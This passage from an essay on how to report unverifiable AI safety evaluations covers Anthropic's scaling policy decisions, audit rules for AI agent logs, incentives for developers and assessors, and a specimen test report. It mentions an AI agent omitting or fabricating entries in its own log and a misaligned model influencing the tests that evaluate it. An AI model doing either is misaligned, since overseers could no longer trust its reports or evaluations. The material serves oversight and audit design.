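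Anthropic's most recent delay is an example of a restriction in practice. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company postponed the public release of its newest model and limited its employees' use of it. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that the classifiers meant to block misuse were not yet good enough for a more capable model. This is closer to a failed test than an unverifiable result, but the response has what a restrict-and-retest rule needs: a limit on use, work to do in the meantime and a date for review. It lacks a public condition for ending the delay. Amodei said that the company could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", and outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has good reasons to be satisfied.

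### Anthropic's "cannot rule out" judgements

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its written policy set capability thresholds and required stronger protections if a model reached one, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. An unverifiable result therefore had the same consequence as confirmation that the model had reached the threshold.

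The protections come in AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The baseline, ASL-2, includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and guarding its weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 adds defences against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 without having determined whether the model needed it, and might remove the protections if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

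This was a "treat as fail" rule, yet Anthropic still released the model. It could do so because failing meant adding safeguards rather than withholding the model. The safeguards were a fairly small burden. The new classifiers blocked a narrow class of weapons information and required moderately more computing, though they sometimes affected legitimate questions too.

By February 2026, Anthropic's tests were becoming less useful for ruling thresholds out. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company repeated a warning from the previous model's card that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". One threshold was the ability to do the entire job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. The company considered this easy to rule out for models below certain benchmark scores, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those scores. Anthropic therefore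 relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees.

None of the 16 thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools built around it, but some thought it already could with sufficiently powerful ones. This was a real possibility, because an experimental set-up had more than doubled the model's performance on one of the tests.

A survey like this is weak evidence. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of staff, they could plausibly all have agreed while up to 17% of their colleagues disagreed. More importantly, asking more employees would not have helped much if they had all seen the same demonstrations and worked with the same tools. They were also judging their employer's product. Still, people who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that a saturated benchmark misses, so the survey was better than relying on the benchmarks alone.

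Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it still met both requirements for a model that had. It prepared a report on sabotage risks, and the model already had ASL-3 security. In effect, the company treated the result as a fail so that complying with its policy would not depend on a subjective judgement.

Anthropic handled its doubts about weapons differently. The next threshold concerned substantial help for the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic admitted to "a substantial degree of uncertainty" but judged that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold and kept it at ASL-3. Some evidence supported this, since people in an expert trial got slightly less help from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5 and still made critical errors. But "does not cross" is a weaker finding than "sufficiently far below", the standard in the 2025 rule. Writing another report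 was also probably much easier than moving to a higher level of protection, so developers may be more willing to apply a cautious default when it requires little of them.

### Where Anthropic's policy stands now

Anthropic rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026, less than three weeks after it published the Opus 4.6 card. Version 3.4 took effect in July. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on December 2, still lists that version as current (Anthropic, 2026).

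Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer sets a fixed list of controls for each future capability level. The company still uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to describe the protections on existing models, and plans to maintain or improve on those in ASL-3. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report in which it assesses the danger from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. The default is now mostly to refer uncertain results to named people.

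The policy also recommends that all frontier developers make a strong argument for safety once they reach certain thresholds, which would put the burden of proof on the developers. But Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally", because the world might become less safe if one company paused while less careful competitors continued.

This argument can greatly raise the decision threshold. If competitors would cause half of the harm anyway, releasing a dangerous system adds only 50 units of harm instead of 100, and the developer can accept about a 2% chance that the system is dangerous, instead of 1%. If competitors would cause 99 of the 100 units, the threshold rises to 50%. The calculation may be correct for each company, but if they all rely on it, each can justify a release that none of them would have made alone. Anthropic's policy partly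 guards against this by requiring the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust to also approve the Risk Report if this reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

Opinions of the rewrite differ. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* considers it better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both views can be right. A default rule is most useful when following it is burdensome, but that is also when a company that can rewrite its own rule may do so.

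The policy's threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic determines that AI could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, states that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

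As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. Acting on expectations also makes sense, because by the time a benchmark trend shows that progress has doubled, the research behind it has already happened. But the change makes the result harder to check. METR had seen forecasts for future models that Anthropic did not let it publish, so readers know the conclusion but not most of the evidence for it.

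Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically stop anything. The policy's plans for that stage include logging all critical AI development and having AI search the logs for security threats, and Anthropic says in the filing that it is still "evaluating the implications". The policy also requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. It is unclear whether this requirement applies when the determination is based on future models, since it may not identify any current model that has crossed. Reports that state a threshold should also state what it applies to and what happens when it is met.

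### Should silence count as a violation?

Evidence can be missing by accident or by choice, and a default rule for unverifiable verdicts has to deal with both. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a three-way rule for checking claims against records. A claim that every action followed a policy is "contradicted" if the records establish one violation. It is "supported" if independent evidence shows that the records cover every action and each one complied. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor has to name the missing record.

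In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the company. The auditor rewrites this as a claim that every such email with attachments sent in March had prior approval from a signed-in person. For one email, the authorization server's complete log contains no approval, so the claim is contradicted. For another, the firm lost the server's log for that hour during a storage migration. Somebody may have approved that email, so the verdict is undecidable. The auditor reports the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

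The chapter leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is silent, and whether "silence ever count[s] as a violation". The example suggests that silence should not count as a violation of the approval policy, because the auditor would be asserting something that may be false. It can count as a violation of a duty to keep records, if the firm had one. The firm can then face the same restriction as it would after a proven violation, without anybody claiming to know what happened in the missing hour.

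It also matters who wrote the record. Zhao proves, under simplifying assumptions, that an auditor who reads only the agent's own log can never justify a "supported" verdict, because the agent could have left out a violation and the log would look the same. Signing the log doesn't help, since a signature protects only what the log contains. In an experiment Zhao cites, a tamper-evident log kept by an agent's own software revealed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

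Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was evaluating it and to analyse the results. The company did not consider this a significant risk for that model, but acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it. A verdict report should therefore identify who or what produced each piece of evidence.

### When a developer gains by withholding access

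If an unverifiable result counts as a pass, a developer that expects to fail can refuse access and pass anyway. Refusal can therefore be evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose 3% of models are dangerous, every developer of a dangerous model refuses access, and 10% of the other developers refuse for honest reasons such as protecting trade secrets. Refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability of danger from 3% to about 24%. If all developers routinely refuse, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 3%.

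Both figures are above the 1% threshold, so the bank can hold back the model without deciding whether the developer is hiding something. The threshold is a better basis for a default than suspicion, which is hard to prove and unfair to developers with good reasons for withholding evidence. The rule can still disadvantage honest developers, but they can usually avoid this by showing the evidence to an assessor under a confidentiality agreement.

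Such an agreement works only if the assessor can report what is missing. When Anthropic redacted METR's study of Anthropic's research, METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. More continuous access may also help. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic has embedded METR and other outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to its models. This removes one excuse for an unverifiable verdict, but evaluators who work inside a company every day may find it harder to stay independent of it.

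A developer that doesn't refuse access can still grant it too late for a useful test. The default restriction should therefore start when the assessor asks for access and stay in place until the test is finished. Otherwise, the developer could wait for it to run out.

### When an assessor gains by never concluding

An assessor who fears blame may report "unverifiable" even when the evidence supports a verdict of match or drift, because a later disaster would not prove "unverifiable" wrong.

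Forensic scientists have argued about this problem for years. Firearms examiners compare marks on spent cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them, and can answer "identification", "elimination" or "inconclusive". In 2014, David Baldwin and colleagues at Ames Laboratory in Iowa published a test of 218 examiners with these results:

| Examiner's answer | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
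| Identification | 1,075 | 22 |
| Inconclusive | 11 | 735 |
| Elimination | 4 | 1,421 |
| Total | 1,090 | 2,178 |

The 22 false identifications are 1.0% of all comparisons between different guns, or 1.5% without the inconclusive answers, which is how a council of science advisers to the US president calculated the rate in 2016. If every inconclusive answer counts as an error, the rate for these comparisons is 34.8%. A defendant and a prosecutor could therefore quote very different error rates from the same study.

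Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that a firearms examiner's inconclusive answer can be a mistake if the marks were good enough for a conclusion. They also argued that if inconclusive answers never count as mistakes, examiners can lower their error rates by avoiding hard cases. Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler replied that inconclusive answers are not errors, because an examiner who gives one has not said anything false about the gun.

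Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. A defendant wants to know how often an identification is wrong, and inconclusive answers don't raise that rate. A laboratory checking its examiners' work should care how often they fail to reach a conclusion that the evidence supports. Counting all 735 inconclusive answers as errors would be too harsh for that purpose, because some of the marks may have been too poor to support a conclusion.

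The table also shows that an "inconclusive" answer was strong evidence in a suspect's favour. Examiners gave it for 33.7% of the comparisons between different guns but only 1.0% of those from the same gun, so it was about 33 times as likely if the guns were different. Laboratory rules may explain much of this. All the guns in the study were the same model, and some laboratories don't allow examiners to eliminate a gun whose general features match. Their examiners may have judged that the guns were different but reported "inconclusive" as required. A jury that treated the answer as neutral would have missed this evidence.

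Suppose an AI assessor loses *w* in reputation for a wrong verdict and *u* for an unverifiable one. Reaching a conclusion is then worthwhile if the chance of being wrong is below *u*/*w*. With *w* = 20 and *u* = 1, the assessor concludes when more than 95% sure. If *u* is zero, the assessor needs certainty and will almost never conclude. If impatient clients raise *u* to 10, the assessor will conclude when just over 50% sure. The penalty for an unverifiable verdict should therefore be above zero but much smaller than the penalty for a wrong one.

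One way to discourage assessors from giving unverifiable verdicts without good reason is to include some models whose status is already known, without telling the assessor which they are, and publish how often each kind gets an unverifiable verdict. Another is to have a second assessor review a sample of unverifiable cases using the same evidence. Zhao's requirement to name the missing record also helps, because an assessor who can't say what would have settled the question may not have had a good reason to leave it open.

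### A specimen report

The report below is for an invented test of the bank's model on December 1, 2026. The last column shows whether each field is based on evidence or on a judgement made in this design.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Unverifiable | Judgement: it comes before any number so that readers see it first, but nobody has tested this order on AI reports |
| Reason code | Too few data | Evidence: inconclusive medical results with different causes need different responses |
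| Claim | The model complies with 2% of harmful requests of the kinds listed in the test plan | Judgement: Zhao's worksheet has a similar field, but Zhao did not test the method |
| Reference | Developer's test report, version 3 | Evidence: correcting a reference can reverse a verdict |
| System version | Dated model name, fingerprint codes seen during the test, the bank's instructions and filter | Evidence: a single OpenAI model name returned at least 37 codes in three months |
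| Tolerance | 1 percentage point either way, fixed on November 23 | Evidence for fixing it before the test; judgement for its size |
| Result | 4 harmful answers in 200 requests; 95% interval 0.5% to 5.0% | Evidence: the bank's measurement |
| Source of records | Requests and answers from the bank's gateway; fingerprint codes from the developer | Evidence: outside logs caught omissions that an agent's own log missed |
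| Not tested | Other languages, long conversations, rare catastrophic harms, whether the model recognised the test | Evidence: rewording a request can change the rate of harmful answers by orders of magnitude |
| Expiry date | December 31, 2026, or earlier if a change detector raises an alarm | Judgement, with some evidence about how often models change |
| Next step | Send 3,000 new requests by December 15. Until then, staff approve any change to a customer's account. If the result is still unverifiable, the head of model risk decides by December 18 and gives written reasons | Judgement: the bank's default rule, based on its own costs |

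The bank planned for two tests, so it uses a 95% interval in each instead of the 90% interval in the earlier example. The wider intervals keep the overall chance of a false match at about 5%. If the model's true rate is 2%, the 3,000 new requests have about a 95% chance of producing a match. If the rate is close to 3%, they will probably produce another unverifiable verdict, so the report already names the person who would then decide.

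The expiry date is partly a guess. Chauvin and colleagues found suspected changes that work out to roughly one per 20 endpoints each month, so a month is a reasonable limit for a bank that can tolerate about a 5% chance of an unnoticed change. A hospital might want a week. The restriction on account changes stays in place after the report expires, so nobody gains by letting the date pass.

The bank chooses the tolerance and writes the next step, and the assessor writes everything else above that step. The report should show who is responsible for each part. If the assessor's name appeared under the whole page, a reader could mistake the bank's decision to keep using the model for the assessor's opinion that it was safe.
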